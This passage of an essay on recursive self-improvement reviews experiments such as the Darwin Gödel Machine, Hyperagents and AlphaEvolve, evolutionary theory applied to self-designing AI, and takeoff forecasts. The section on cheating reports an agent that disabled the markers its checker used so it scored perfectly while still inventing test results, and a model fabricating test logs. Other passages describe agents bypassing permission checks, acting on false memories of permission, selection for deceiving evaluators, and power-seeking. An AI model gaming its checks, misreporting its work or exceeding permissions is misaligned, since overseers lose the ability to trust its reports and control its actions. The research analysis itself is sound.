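The SWE-bench run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours, and cost about $22,000. About 41 of the agents could still edit code, and testing each of those on 60 tasks cost about $350, so at least $14,000 went on testing. A language model that wrote code instantly would have left most of that cost unchanged. The better agents also tended to cost more to run, so part of the improvement came from spending more on each task.

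### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Zhang and colleagues tried three changes to the DGM:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
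| Greedy: always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive achieved almost nothing, but this result overstates the benefit of open-ended search, because that version had to build on its latest agent even when the last change had been a bad one. The greedy version could go back to an earlier agent, as programmers can with their code. Removing the archive had lowered the SWE-bench score by 27 percentage points, and the greedy version recovered nearly 17 of them. The remaining 10 points, and 8 on Polyglot, are a better estimate of what the DGM gained by exploring agents that were not the best so far.

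Self-modification made a similar difference. When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so almost two-thirds of the gain did not require recursion. The gains without self-modification soon tapered off, however, and a longer run might have widened the gap.

The comparison is also uneven because a run without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a run of the full DGM. Every version had 80 iterations, but the full system produced more working agents, and working agents went through more tests. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on Polyglot three times and it averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They report no repeats for the other versions, so it is hard to tell how much of an 8-point or 10-point gap was luck.

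The greedy version, which always built on its best agent, matters most for the argument about takeoff. It nearly doubled its starting score on SWE-bench. Open-ended search looks faster, at least over 80 iterations, but the experiment does not show that self-improvement requires it.

The DGM also had a fixed goal. People chose the tasks, and an agent that solved all of them would no longer be eligible for selection. Hughes and colleagues would call it finitely open-ended at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, as the mazes and robots did.

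### Did the improver improve?

A program that gets better at its tasks does not always get better at improving itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that merely last into later versions from "recursive development", which alters how a system generates, evaluates or accepts its next changes. By this standard, a rising benchmark score is not enough to tell which of the two has happened.

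The DGM assumes that an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a programming task. Comparison with a version without self-modification, in which the starting agent made every change, supports this. That version plateaued early, and 32.5 percent of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 percent for the full DGM.

However, the version without an archive did modify itself, and it too produced few working agents (32.5 percent). Rewriting the improver evidently did not help unless the search could also recover from bad rewrites. The improvement that did occur may also have come simply from better editing tools, which give a one-time gain that does not compound. The starting agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which becomes awkward as the code grows, while its descendants had tools for precise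 edits.

Two important parts of the improver could not change. The o1 model always chose what to improve, following instructions that people had written, and the language model that did the programming stayed the same.

A test with other models shows how much this second limit matters. The DGM had evolved its Polyglot agent using OpenAI's o3-mini for the benchmark tasks. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent, its score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 32.0 percent, a slightly larger gain than 80 iterations of rewriting the agent's code had produced. With the same Claude model, the evolved agent scored 33.3 percent, only 1.3 points more than the starting agent.

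On SWE-bench, by contrast, the evolved code raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. The code around a model can therefore help a great deal, but how much it helps depends on the model and the task. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models can manage with simpler code on current benchmarks, and they propose letting the DGM rewrite the training program as well. Each iteration would then probably take longer and cost more, since training a model needs far more computation than editing an agent.

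*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows that if the language model, the evaluator and other outside resources stay fixed, one unchanging program could in principle simulate the whole self-improvement process, including the growing archive and every rewrite. Self-modification therefore doesn't make any uncomputable task computable. This limit has little bearing on takeoff speed, because a program can still become much faster at tasks that were already computable.

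### Cheating and the limits of a test

Every improvement in the DGM depends on its evaluator, and one experiment showed how an agent can defeat that evaluator. Given very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a record of tests it had not run, including their results. Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM the task of fixing this.

The checker relied on markers that the agent's code inserted into the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own writing, the checker flagged the result as invented. An agent could score up to 2 points for inventing no results and using real tools throughout.

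Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Agents in its lineage had tried methods such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had stopped the code from inserting the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker therefore detected no invented results, although the problem remained. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they found that agents cheated more often when the code was visible.

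In the main experiments, o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues searched the logs and code for memorised answers and found none. The gains with other models and on other benchmarks also suggest that most of the improvement was real.

Cheating is more serious than a single wrong answer because later versions of a program can inherit it. Gong and colleagues imagine a coding agent that gets around a permission check, saves the trick as a reusable skill and earns a high score for it. Later versions could keep using the trick, models trained on their work could learn it, and a faster self-improvement loop would spread such faults more quickly.

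A fixed test also limits the progress of agents that don't cheat. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) says that an agent's improvement slows or stalls once it has learned everything the test can measure. The Cambridge team and its collaborators have developed a method intended to keep agents improving beyond that point.

### Judging agents by their descendants

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to what its descendants can do. Bulls give no milk, so dairy farmers judge them by their daughters' milk. In the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues similarly judged self-improving agents by how well their descendants performed.

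Their measure is "clade-level metaproductivity". A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, a concept associated with the biologist Julian Huxley, after whom the program is named. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, the program combines the results of the whole clade to estimate how promising the ancestor is as a source of further improvements.

The program uses a method called Thompson sampling to decide which agent to extend. For each clade, it works out a range of plausible success rates and draws one value at random from it. It then extends the agent whose clade has the highest draw. Suppose one clade has solved 36 of 60 tasks and another 3 of 5. Both have a success rate of 60 percent, but the second clade's range is much wider because it rests on fewer tests. The program will therefore sometimes draw a very high value for the second clade and extend its agent.

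Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. Their proof connects testing with the original theory, but a real program must estimate the value from a limited number of descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes the method as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal.

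The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects agents for their ability to produce better successors, which a takeoff would require. Selecting for this ability does not show that it has increased, however. A test would be to give early and late agents the same starting program and the same number of attempts, and see which improved it more.

### Testing the improver in Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* reports a check of this kind. The researchers, two of whom had worked on the DGM, wanted to remove the assumption that doing a task well makes an agent good at improving itself. An agent that learned to write better poetry, for example, might not get better at editing its own code.

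A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which carries out tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. The meta agent can also decide what to improve, which o1 did in the DGM. The language model, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

On programming tasks, the hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. They did much better on two other tasks. Their accuracy in predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71 percent. Their performance in writing the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

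Much of the rise from 0 to 71 percent could have come from fixing the format of the agent's answers. The starting agent scored nothing because it did not answer in the required format, whereas tossing a coin would score about 50 percent. The DGM also reached 59 percent after researchers adapted it to the task by hand, and the difference between 59 and 71 percent was not statistically significant.

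Hyperagents without an archive had a median score of 0 on the paper task over five runs. The confidence interval had an upper bound of 56 percent, so at least one of those runs must have done well. The archive made success much more reliable, but this result does not show that it was necessary.

The most important experiment tested the meta agents on a new task, grading answers to Mathematical Olympiad problems. Researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, stopped their meta agents from changing any further, and gave each 50 iterations to produce a better grader. They measured the gain in accuracy, and also tried passing on only one part of each hyperagent:

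| What the run inherited from earlier evolution | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the hyperagents had become better at making improvements and could use that ability on an unfamiliar task. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM had a median gain of 0 in the same kind of test. These results are much better evidence that a system is getting better at making improvements than a rising score on programming tasks is.

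The evolved meta agents had developed the habit of recording how each version performed, with notes on what might have caused the result. In one note, an agent observed that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining their strengths. In a later note, an agent wrote that a correction had gone too far.

The formatting problem affects this test too, because the starting grader also scored 0. An improver that solved the problem early would gain a large advantage over one that never did. When researchers started instead from a good human-designed grader, a hyperagent raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

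The advantage also faded in longer runs. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with the inherited improvements reached 64 percent accuracy and those starting from scratch reached 61 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier evolution gave a head start, but there was no clear evidence that it raised final accuracy.

To show acceleration, researchers would need to test a series of improvers, not just an old one and a new one, on the same unfamiliar task and see whether the gains grew or shrank from one to the next. Ord's chain of machines shows that every step can be an improvement while the total gain stays small. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

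### AIDE² and two levels of research

In July 2026 the company Weco AI applied the same idea to a research agent. Its earlier system, AIDE, improves machine-learning programs by trying many versions and building on the promising ones. AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites the research agent. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the system worked on its own for eight days, and the rewritten agent beat one that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

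According to AI Engineer, the outer loop selected improvements under fixed evaluation budgets. The fixed budgets are a useful safeguard because a new version could otherwise be selected just for running more experiments, and a takeoff depends on getting more progress from the same resources. The comparison with two years of human work is less informative about speed, because people had to discover what a good research agent looks like, while AIDE² could start from their design and use language models that may have learned from similar work.

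AI Agent Store (2026) reports that Weco claims "Level-1" recursive self-improvement. The inner research agent did get better, and since it and the outer loop both improve programs by experiment, a better inner agent would plausibly also be better at improving agents. But the reported improvement is only in the inner agent's work. A direct test would compare the new agent with the old one at running the outer loop, giving both the same budget and a starting agent that neither had seen.

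### AlphaEvolve and a gain of 1 percent

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs but does not rewrite its own code. A user supplies a starting program and a fixed way of scoring it. Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scorer tests each new version, and an archive keeps successful programs for Gemini to build on.

AlphaEvolve improved part of the software for training Gemini. It made a key matrix multiplication 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The DGM's language model stayed fixed, whereas AlphaEvolve helped to produce the next Gemini slightly sooner, and that model could then power AlphaEvolve.

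The feedback from this gain alone is tiny, since a 100-day training run would finish only one day earlier. If AlphaEvolve found another 1 percent for every new model, ten generations would shorten training by 9.6 percent in total, and halving it would take 69. This assumes that equally good improvements remain to be found. Judging from the figures, this operation took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that.

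A shorter run also does not make the next model better at finding improvements. Google could use the saved time for extra training, but about 1 percent more computation would make little difference. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better training methods normally cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that rate, a 1 percent saving equals a little over three days of progress.

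Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the threefold improvement to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. About 110 independent savings of 1 percent would cut the computation needed to a third. An AI system that found that many in a year would match the current pace of improvement in training methods. To produce an explosion, it would have to find them much faster, and the models it helped to train would have to be better at finding the next ones.

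## How AI systems designing their successors differ from organisms

Researchers have tested self-rewriting programs one at a time, whereas biologists have a general mathematical theory of how selection changes a population. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) adapted that theory to AI systems that design their successors, which required replacing its account of mutation.

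### From a landscape to a tree

In the standard theory, each type of organism has a fitness f, the rate at which it reproduces, and some offspring mutate into other types. Without mutation, average fitness never falls. Each generation, it rises by the variance of f divided by the mean of f. If half of a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation has a mean of 2.5. This rule is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

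Mutation can pull average fitness back down, because most mutations are harmful. Biologists often picture a mutating population as taking a random walk across a landscape where height stands for fitness. On a tall but narrow peak, many offspring land on the slopes below. Harris gives a formula for the resulting loss of growth when peaks are bell-shaped. With two traits, a population on a peak as narrow as a typical mutation loses 62 percent of its growth rate, and one on a peak ten times as wide loses about 10 percent. A narrow peak of height 10 then supports long-run growth of 3.8 per generation and a broad peak of height 5 supports 4.5, so the population on the lower peak eventually outgrows the other.

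The fitness landscape makes sense for organisms because mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. An AI that designs its successor may produce something that barely resembles itself. It will also almost certainly never return to an earlier program by chance, because the number of programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of those programs would crash or run forever without producing anything.

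Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an endless tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. Each branch has a probability that depends only on how the program runs. People can't choose which successors a program proposes, but they can decide whether to run them because they control fitness, which here means the computing resources they give to a program's descendants.

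Harris describes this as a directed walk. In the mathematics, "directed" means only that the walk never returns to an earlier program, not that designers know what will help. The branches can have any probabilities, so a program in this model can be a very good designer or a very bad one.

### A small tree worked by hand

In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The difference is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on.

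The amount of each program multiplied by its fitness gives the total amount of its successors, which is split equally between its two successor programs. One unit of the first program yields half a unit with fitness 0.5 and half a unit with fitness 1.5. The weaker half then yields 0.25 units of successors and the stronger half 0.75.

| Generation | Fitness values | Share descended from the fitter first successor | Mean fitness |
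|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 3 | eight values from 0.125 to 1.875 | 90% | 1.45 |

Mean fitness approaches 2, though no program reaches it. Each designer in this tree is as likely to make things worse as better, so selection produces all of the improvement, as it does among bacteria. Replacing the landscape with a tree does not by itself make evolution faster.

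Harris measures a program's long-term success by its lineage exponent, the factor by which its total number of descendants multiplies per generation in the long run. If one unit of program n leaves Zₙ(s) units of descendants after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s), where that limit exists. In the example, the fitter first successor has an exponent of 2. The weaker one has an exponent of 1, because the fitness of even its best descendants can only approach 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so its line's share of the population shrinks toward zero.

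A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to its exponent. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times the size of B's. After three generations, B's line is ahead by 4 to 3, and it then doubles every generation while A's stays the same size. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored agents by their descendants for a similar reason.

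### When does fitness rise?

Programs do not automatically improve in this model. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this because there are no alternative successors to select between.

Harris then adds one of two conditions. The weaker one, "η-preservation", requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. Let f* be the upper limit on the fitness of any program in the tree. The geometric mean of the population's fitness over time then cannot stay below ηf*. With η at 0.1 and f* at 3, this floor is only 0.3, and average fitness may rise and fall forever.

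The stronger condition, "η-locking", requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Under this condition, if f* is finite, average fitness converges to f*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

Suppose the first program has a fitness of 3, its successor has a fitness of 2 and all later designs have a fitness of 1. Without locked copies, average fitness is 1 from the second generation on. If a tenth of each program's offspring are locked copies, those of the first program make up 10 percent of the first generation, 14 percent of the second, 31 percent of the third, 54 percent of the fourth and 73 percent of the fifth. Average fitness climbs back towards 3, even though no program designs a successor fitter than itself.

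Locking preserves good designs but doesn't create them. The theorem guarantees that selection will eventually find the best designs in the tree, but how good those are depends on the tree, which Harris leaves open. The process also plateaus, because almost the whole population eventually consists of locked copies that design nothing new.

If reachable fitness has no upper limit, average fitness keeps reaching higher values, but useless programs can still make up a large share of the population at any time. The total number of descendants also grows faster than any exponential. However, fitness here is an allocation of computing resources, and deciding to give a program a million times more computing power does not create the computers to supply it, so the result does not prove that an intelligence explosion will occur.

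Harris's theory is of limited help in forecasting a takeoff. It counts generations but does not specify how long each one lasts, which is the subject of Toby Ord's model. It also leaves out communication between AI systems, and it assumes that programs cannot merge their code or change how they design successors in response to what others do. The theory is more useful for working out what each difference between AI systems and organisms would change.

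### Directed and blind variation

Boudry and Friederich consider directedness the most important of these differences. Engineers understand AI systems well enough to predict some of the effects of a change. Aircraft design similarly combines trial and error with knowledge of aerodynamics. If one in a thousand random changes helps, and one in ten of a designer's proposals does, the designer needs a hundredth as many tests to find an improvement. Directed variation therefore makes improvement faster and, in Harris's terms, raises the probability of the branches that lead upwards.

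How much faster AI systems can improve by designing their successors than organisms can by evolving depends on how well the designer can predict results. Boudry accepts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that evolutionary methods often beat deliberate design on problems with too many combinations to work through. A designer may also reject a change that looks harmful but would have made a later improvement possible, like the mutations that came just before the EQU logic function evolved in Avida.

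Steven Byrnes argues that people will design the learning algorithm of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) rather than evolve it. Natural selection produced a human brain that learns. To repeat that process, developers would have to let an automatic search find a learning algorithm that nobody had designed. Byrnes points out that programmers normally write the learning algorithm themselves and use automatic search only for details such as numerical settings.

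Evolving the algorithm would also take a great deal of time or hardware, because each candidate would have to learn for a long time before anyone could judge it. If each one needed a month, testing a million candidates one after another would take more than 80,000 years, and testing them all at once would take a million times as much hardware as testing one.

On this view, the code that people write corresponds to the genome, and training corresponds to a lifetime of learning. If so, we can't estimate how long AI will take from the hundreds of millions of years that natural selection took to produce human brains. But engineers might take decades to find the right idea, so Byrnes's argument removes a reason to expect slow progress without showing that progress will be fast. The argument also applies to AI that improves itself. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to think that an AI planning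 its own development would choose changes more blindly than people do.

### Large and small changes

Most mutations alter very little of an organism's DNA, while an engineer can discard a whole design and start again. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to advance partly through such leaps, whether people or AI systems make them. A leap can skip over poor designs that would block a series of small steps. It can also lose everything that worked before, and Fisher's theorem does not rule out such losses when changes are large. Larger changes can therefore speed up or slow down progress, depending on how much of the old design survives.

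*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) explains that organisms have ways of making large changes safely. In one experiment, fruit flies with a gene active in the wrong place grew eye-like structures on their wings, with light-sensitive cells. The flies couldn't see with them, but the experiment showed that a small change can set off a complete, ready-made process. Muscles, nerves and blood vessels also grow to fit whatever bones are there, so a mutation that lengthens a leg bone does not need matching mutations in the tissues around it.

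Erden's main criticism of current AI is that it lacks this ability to build on working parts. A neural network trained on one task and then another often can no longer do the first, because training adjusts the whole network at once. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but Erden thinks this becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows.

This is a limitation of neural networks, but agents also have code outside the network. When one Darwin Gödel Machine agent gained a tool for replacing exact pieces of text, its descendants kept the tool and added others. A program that uses a shared code library can also benefit from improvements to the library without being changed itself. In this respect, software already has something like the reusable parts that Erden wants.

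### Inheriting what a predecessor learned

An animal's offspring don't inherit what it learned, which was the bottleneck in Pope's account of the human leap. A self-improving agent can pass on its notes, tools and tested code, and developers can train a new model on the work of an old one. Improvement is faster because each generation starts where the last one finished.

AI systems can also inherit improvements from more than one lineage. Boudry and Friederich point out that organisms get most of their traits from one or two parents, while companies borrow ideas from their competitors. Lenski's bacteria could not combine beneficial mutations from different lineages. If ten laboratories each find a different improvement and the improvements are compatible, sharing them gives every laboratory all ten. The branches of Harris's tree never rejoin, so the model leaves out one of the main ways software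 could advance faster than bacteria.

Successors inherit mistakes too. Gong and colleagues describe how an agent may summarise its experience inaccurately and turn the summary into a reusable skill, whose apparent success then reinforces the error. The agent may also store a method that was safe in one situation as a general rule, without the conditions that made it safe. In one of the tests they cite, agents with false memories of having permission took actions that nobody had authorised. A system that keeps everything can therefore slow down later, when someone has to find a fault that many newer parts depend on.

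### Exact copying

Animal and plant cells generally make at most one error per 10 billion letters of DNA they copy, according to figures that Boudry and Friederich cite. A computer can copy a program and then check that every bit matches. Perfect copying would stop blind evolution, which depends on copying errors for new variation. Most computer viruses spread without evolving because their copies don't vary.

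Exact copying helps when new designs come from somewhere other than copying errors. In Harris's formula for peaks, the population on the narrow peak of height 10 grows at the full rate of 10 if nothing mutates. This matters for software because a single wrong character can ruin a program, so most programs are on very narrow peaks. Locked copies are also exact, and they rescued the population whose designers kept making things worse.

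Exact copying therefore speeds up improvement indirectly. It produces no new ideas, but it lets developers try a risky change without losing the best existing version. Harris's locked copies receive a share of computing power in every generation, whereas developers can keep an old version in storage at almost no cost. Exact copying also lets developers with enough computers run many copies of a good AI researcher as soon as they have one.

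### Domestication and chosen selection

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with animal breeding. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems so far are fully domesticated, because developers decide what to build, test and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

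The comparison between AI and domesticated animals began as an answer to fears that evolution would make AI selfish. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient, although competition among those dogs to reproduce was ruthless. Under domestication, the result depends on what the breeders want, so it can also be harmful, as with fighting dogs.

The comparison with selective breeding has mixed implications for the speed of AI progress. Breeders can select directly for a trait that no wild environment would favour, but only if they can recognise it. Genewein and colleagues regard evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. Developers would need tests that measure general ability, still work when AI systems are better than people, and keep pace with the systems they test. Nobody has solved this problem, and without a solution, self-improvement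 could stall or make systems worse.

Harris proves a related result about deception. Suppose an AI's fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from its capability and one from deceiving the people who judge it. With locking and a finite limit on fitness, selection drives both parts to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 4, the population's fitness approaches 14.

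In this model, Harris assumes that deception and capability are independent, so deception doesn't make the AI less capable. It does waste resources if it leads people to choose the wrong designs. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests. This would remove the reward for fooling people but not for exploiting the test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it removed the markers its automatic checker relied on.

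Selection by people is faster than natural selection where there is a reliable evaluator that takes little time or compute to run, as for mathematical proofs and chip code. It is slower where people have to judge each generation themselves, or where the evaluator favours designs that only look better.

### Competition as natural selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks that competition between companies already amounts to natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the case, Hendrycks relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

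- individuals in a population differ;
- the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce;
- offspring tend to inherit the differences.

AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies release many systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. No company has to intend the overall result. Because AI generations are short and copying is fast, complex adaptations could appear very quickly. Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to be selfish and power-seeking.

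Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that sheepdog breeding meets them too. The conditions do not specify where variation comes from or who does the selecting, while the conclusion about selfishness comes from cases in which selection was blind. Their reply is convincing, but Hendrycks still has a good point about markets, since an industry may end up in a state that no company chose even if each company chooses carefully.

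The same reply applies to speed. Lenski's bacteria, whose gains kept slowing, meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution, and so would a line of AI agents that doubled in ability every month. We therefore can't predict how fast a process will go from the fact that it counts as evolution.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a distinction like Boudry and Friederich's. In "breeder" scenarios, people control reproduction and decide what counts as fitness. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises without human control, as it did in Tierra. Müller and his co-authors worry that AI is moving from breeder to ecosystem scenarios, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as one example. Boudry objects that people chose that program's benchmarks and so determined which agents reproduced.

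They also object to the comparison with farm animals. Breeders selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which did not affect whether people could control them. Developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that has let people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only play chess, so they are weak evidence about AI systems that can act in the world and design their successors.

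In a statement about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, Steels says, "The potential speed of AI evolution is deeply alarming." According to the statement, AI could evolve quickly because AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations. Critics who say that evolution is a poor guide to AI rely on these same differences between AI and organisms.

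### Genetic, memetic and cooperative self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues keep the comparison with human evolution but divide recursive self-improvement into three kinds:

- **Genetic** self-improvement changes the design of the AI, including its code and the chips it runs on.
- **Memetic** self-improvement, named after the "meme" as a unit of culture, works through data that later systems can reuse, such as proofs, software tools and notes.
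- **Cooperative** self-improvement works through division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, and the group spends the savings on more members and new specialities.

AlphaZero's self-improvement was memetic, because it learned from its own games while its design stayed fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved genetically when it rewrote its own tools, while the notes that hyperagents kept on earlier versions were memetic. Cooperative self-improvement has fewer clear examples. Groups of AI agents now benefit mostly from working in parallel, and their specialities are often just different instructions to the same model.

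Human genes change slowly, so most of the gains in human ability since our species appeared have come from culture and cooperation. AI systems have quick and detailed access to their own "genes", so Genewein and colleagues think genetic improvement could matter much more for AI than it has for people. This answers critics who reject the analogy with evolution because organisms can't edit themselves. But it treats slow genetic change as peculiar to organisms, so the history of life can no longer be used to set an upper limit on how fast AI could improve.

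AI systems may improve slowly even though they can quickly edit their equivalent of genes. An AI can change a line of training code in seconds, but it may need a long training run to find out whether the change helped. Factories also need time to make newly designed chips. Genewein and colleagues expect larger experiments and physical manufacturing to slow recursive improvement even if the researchers are digital and work at superhuman speed. They want "recursive improvement scaling laws" that could predict from early results when a process will level off, but these do not yet exist.

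### Opposite forecasts from the history of life

Erden uses evolution to argue that a rapid acceleration is possible. The first cells appeared 3.5 to 4 billion years ago, cells with more complex structures 2 to 2.5 billion years ago, multicellular life about 1 billion years ago, vertebrates about 500 million years ago and the human genus about 3 million years ago. The intervals stayed similar or shortened, but Erden argues that each step added far more complexity than the last. Erden attributes this acceleration to evolution reusing processes that already work well, such as building a limb, with small changes.

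Technology also advances by recombining existing parts. Erden sees a technological singularity, in which major breakthroughs come within days or weeks of each other, as a continuation of this trend. AI could drive a singularity only if it could learn continually and build on what it had learned, which Erden thinks current machine learning cannot do. Erden's version of the analogy therefore supports a fast takeoff, but not one from today's methods.

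The list of landmarks is weak evidence of a general law of acceleration, because it covers only the lineage that led to humans. A similar list for bacteria might show no acceleration, and the bacteria in Lenski's flasks improved more and more slowly. The explanation by reuse is more useful than the trend because it identifies something that software could copy.

Boudry, by contrast, considers it very implausible that a rogue AI would improve too quickly for anyone to respond (a fast takeoff). He reasons that in other kinds of evolution, neither side wins outright. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey. Computer viruses and the software that detects them have also kept pace with each other for decades.

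This argument doesn't fit well with Boudry's own view that AI development is unlike evolution in the wild. Predators and prey usually stay in balance because both change at a similar pace and a predator that eats all its prey starves. By definition, one side changes much faster in a fast takeoff. Boudry mentions an exception, that people drove many large animals to extinction, but he attributes it to a clever species meeting dumb ones and says rogue AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI. That is a reasonable point about defence, but it assumes the disputed claim that defenders would improve about as fast as attackers.

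### Creating life in the laboratory

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compares self-improving AI with the origin of life rather than its later evolution. For about seventy years, scientists have tried to make a system from ordinary chemicals that could copy itself, vary and pass on its variations, and so begin to evolve. They have made many of the parts, but reactions that work on their own can fail when combined. In one experiment on making lipids, the fatty molecules of cell membranes, adding one more compound sharply reduced the yield. John Sutherland, a leading researcher in the field, wrote in 2017 that "We are not yet close to achieving this end."

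Klainerman compares organisms and AI systems by how autonomous they are. A living system keeps itself and its evolution going with only energy and materials from its surroundings. An equally autonomous AI would keep improving itself with only computing resources, electricity and data. Klainerman accepts that the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve improve parts of the machinery by which they learn and solve problems, but he argues that improving parts under human direction is radically different from building a process that sustains itself.

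Klainerman adds a second objection that does not depend on biology. Current AI systems improve at objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective would have led a system to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects people to keep supplying the new ideas behind major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future. This resembles the argument that search for a fixed goal eventually stops making progress, and the same reply applies to both: the limit may lie well beyond human ability.

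The comparison with the laboratory suggests that parts that work separately may not work together. One AI system can write code, another can propose experiments and a third can check results, but the three may still fail as a loop because each passes its errors to the next. However, chemists have to produce reliable copying from molecules that don't copy themselves, whereas any computer can copy a program. Engineers can also read a failed program's records and try again within hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for two weeks as a complete but narrow loop.

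A believer in sudden takeoff could also use Klainerman's example. Life may have been very hard to start, but once started it needed no further help and has continued for billions of years. If self-improving AI were similar, a long record of partial successes would not be evidence against a sudden change once the last part was in place.

A fast takeoff does not require full autonomy. The cycle of AI systems designing their successors could speed up greatly even if people still chose the problems and supplied some of the ideas, as long as AI did most of the remaining work.

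## Measured acceleration of AI research at Anthropic

AI companies already run a loop in which people choose most of the problems and AI does a growing share of the rest of the work. Outsiders have examined this loop most closely at Anthropic, where staff use the company's Claude models to write code, set up experiments and help develop the next Claude. Anthropic did not build the loop as open-ended evolution, with a breeding population of agents or a reward for novelty. If the loop speeds up anyway, that counts against the claim that self-improving software must work like evolution.

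Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." Under the broader definition, which only requires an AI system to help build a better one, recursive self-improvement is already happening.

### What METR measured

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the assessment. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment,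 but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not run those models itself.

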